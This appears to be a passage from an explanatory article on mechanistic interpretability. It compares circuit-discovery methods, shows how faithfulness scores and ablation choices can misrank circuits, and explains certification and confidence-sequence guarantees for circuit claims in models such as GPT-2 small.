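That ranking does not hold everywhere. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* compared EAP-IG and ACDC circuits of the same size on the copying task. In models above 160 million parameters, the EAP-IG circuits recovered 2% to 15% of the model's accuracy, while the ACDC circuits recovered 79% to 99%. EAP-IG ranks edges separately, so the highest-scoring edges may not connect into a working circuit.

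InterpBench supplies small models whose mechanisms are known because researchers trained them to follow a specified computation. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran four discovery methods 30 times per task on ten InterpBench tasks and four tasks from ordinary pretrained models, including IOI. They made every circuit the same size as the task's known or published circuit.

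On one InterpBench task, 30 runs of EAP-IG produced 30 different circuits. On average, these matched the full model's answers on 100% of the test, while the known circuit matched them on 99.93%. At most one of the 30 can be the known circuit, so matching the model's answers perfectly is not enough to identify it. Some of the differences may be trivial, though. Expressing the known circuit as edges required keeping every edge leaving each of its nodes, including edges that may do nothing.

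Their main question was whether faithfulness picks the better of two circuits. They called a circuit better if it reproduced the model's answers more often on unseen prompts, and counted a misranking when the other circuit had the better faithfulness score, measured by KL divergence. (For the task about the end year of a war, they counted valid answers instead.) These are the misranking rates among discovered circuits:

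| Method | Pretrained models | InterpBench |
|---|---|---|
| Edge attribution patching | 15.9% | 7.2% |
| EAP-IG | 24.4% | 2.5% |
| ACDC | 20.6% | 8.4% |
| Edge-SP, which learns which edges to keep | 13.2% | 16.2% |

In pretrained models, choosing the wrong circuit on the basis of faithfulness lowered performance by an average of only 1 to 2 percentage points, so the problem is less serious than the error rates suggest. Each test used 100 prompts, so some of these small differences may be noise. KL divergence also covers the whole output distribution, while the behavioural test covers only the answer, so the two need not agree on every pair of closely matched circuits.

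The errors became serious when the team changed the ablation. For edited versions of the published circuit for the war task, misranking rose from 4.4% when the team replaced activations with those from other prompts to 53.4% when it replaced them with zeros, and the average loss from a wrong choice was 25.5 points. This is strong evidence that the two ablations rank circuits differently, but weaker evidence that the ranking with zeros is wrong, because the team always used activations from other prompts to decide which circuit was better.

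Using several scores doesn't solve the problem. In 1,354 comparisons of discovered circuits in pretrained models, the worse circuit scored better on all three of KL divergence, logit difference and probability difference. These scores are far from independent because they come from the same ablated runs.

Geng and colleagues think the errors arise because a circuit's components receive unusual inputs when everything around them is replaced. To test this, they took 100 persistent misrankings and restored the normal values of some signals from outside the circuits. This corrected the ranking in 96 cases, both on the prompts used to choose the signals and on new ones. The result supports their explanation for these cases. But they tried up to 50 restorations for each pair, and we can't tell from the 96 corrections how often the same procedure would overturn a correct ranking.

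### Guarantees against a lucky dataset

If a circuit changes when a few prompts change, one response is to keep only the parts that don't. Anani and colleagues do this with a procedure that works with any discovery method:

1. Make many smaller datasets by deleting each example with a fixed probability.
2. Run the discovery method on each one.
3. Count how often each component or edge appears in the resulting circuits.
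4. Include it if its share of the votes is above a threshold τ, exclude it if the share of votes against it is above τ, and otherwise make no decision.

The certified radius, r, is the number of examples that someone could add, remove or replace without overturning a decision:

r = ⌊log(1.5 − τ) / log p⌋

where p is the probability of deleting an example. If τ = 0.9 and p = 0.9, then r = 4. The reasoning is that an altered example can affect a run only if the run keeps it. With four replacements, the chance that a run keeps at least one of them is 1 − 0.9⁴ = 0.34. An edge with more than 90% of the votes can therefore lose at most 34 percentage points, which still leaves it with a majority.

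The formula guarantees only that a majority of runs will still agree with the original decision, although Anani and colleagues describe the decision as unchanged. Suppose an edge appears in every run until someone adds four bad examples, and then disappears from any run that contains one of them. It would then appear in 0.9⁴ = 66% of runs, below the 90% threshold, so the procedure would no longer make a decision about it. An edge can therefore drop out of the certified circuit, although it can't switch from included to excluded.

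In GPT-2 small, with EAP-IG as the discovery method, certified circuits had up to 80% fewer edges than the usual circuits and were at least as accurate. This suggests that many of the usual edges depend on the particular prompts. The guarantee covers only small edits to one dataset, not a change of ablation or discovery method. If a method makes the same mistake on every dataset, that mistake would be certified too. The MLP blocks that appear in the circuits for all six of Li and Subramani's tasks might well be certified.

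### Guarantees against repeated checking

Researchers often check a score while an experiment is running and stop when it seems good enough. Each check is another chance to be misled by a lucky run of prompts, and an ordinary 95% confidence interval allows for only one check. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) instead uses confidence sequences, which are series of intervals that have a 95% probability of all containing the true average, however often the researcher checks.

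In the simplest version, for scores between 0 and 1, the margin on either side of the average after n tests is

b_n = √(ln(2/δ_n) / 2n), where δ_n = 6δ / (π²n²)

Here δ is the total chance of error, such as 0.05, and δ_n is the part allotted to the nth look. The parts add up to δ, even over infinitely many looks. After 2,000 tests, the margin is 0.070. It would be 0.030 for a single look planned in advance, so being able to stop at any time more than doubles the margin. A more complicated version accounts for how much the scores actually vary, and it reduced the margin to about 0.005 in Asiaee's experiments on IOI.

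Those experiments measured how much of GPT-2 small's normal behaviour returned when Asiaee restored a circuit's heads in a corrupted run. Circuits with 3 to 13 heads recovered 96% to 97% of that behaviour on average, and fewer than 120 tests were enough to establish that each recovered at least 90%. The circuit with only three Name Mover Heads needed 110 tests and the one with 13 heads needed 102, so establishing a high recovery doesn't show whether the other ten heads belong to the mechanism.

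Searching through many circuits also makes it more likely that one passes by luck. If a researcher tests 20 circuits that don't meet the target, and each has an independent 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64%. The simplest correction is to divide the allowed error by the number of circuits, which here gives 0.25% each. Asiaee's method also lets researchers concentrate on interventions that seem likely to expose failures, then give those results less weight so that the average still describes the original range of interventions.

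The guarantee holds only for the chosen score and interventions. Asiaee took a network that recognises handwritten digits, merged one layer's 512 units into 256, and compared the smaller network with the original while swapping units' values between images. The two agreed 98.4% of the time when each unit had a 10% chance of being swapped, but only 55.9% when the chance was 50%. Both figures can be accurate, but neither shows that the smaller network works the same way as the original. Asiaee says the method deals with estimation and doesn't establish whether an explanation captures the model's causal structure.

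### Components, edges and functions

Components (heads and MLP blocks) recur across prompts, and ablating them usually harms performance more than ablating random ones, so a researcher can say that they are necessary for a task. Claiming that they are specific to that task requires a comparison with other tasks, which most component circuits in Li and Subramani's study would fail.

Claims about edges need more support than a single search provides, because the edges it returns can disappear on another dataset. An edge that recurs in repeated searches is a much better candidate than one found only once. Certification can show that an edge survives small changes to the prompts, and edge-level evaluation can show that the chosen edges are enough to produce the behaviour. Neither can show that the model uses only those edges, because other sets may do equally well.

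A claim about what a circuit does can be sound even when its edges are uncertain, provided that someone has tested the function directly. The copying experiments support the claim that rare and common words go through much the same computation, but they don't establish which edges carry it out. Similarly, in Sheng and Fu's sparse model, circuits for proofs that combine several rules contained parts that were missing from the circuits for the separate rules. Ablating these parts lowered accuracy on the combined proofs from at least 97.5% to between 29.5% and 94%, depending on the task, while accuracy on the separate rules stayed above 99%. The extra parts therefore help the model combine rules, even though the sparse model's connection groups overlap with the dense model's hardly more than expected by chance.
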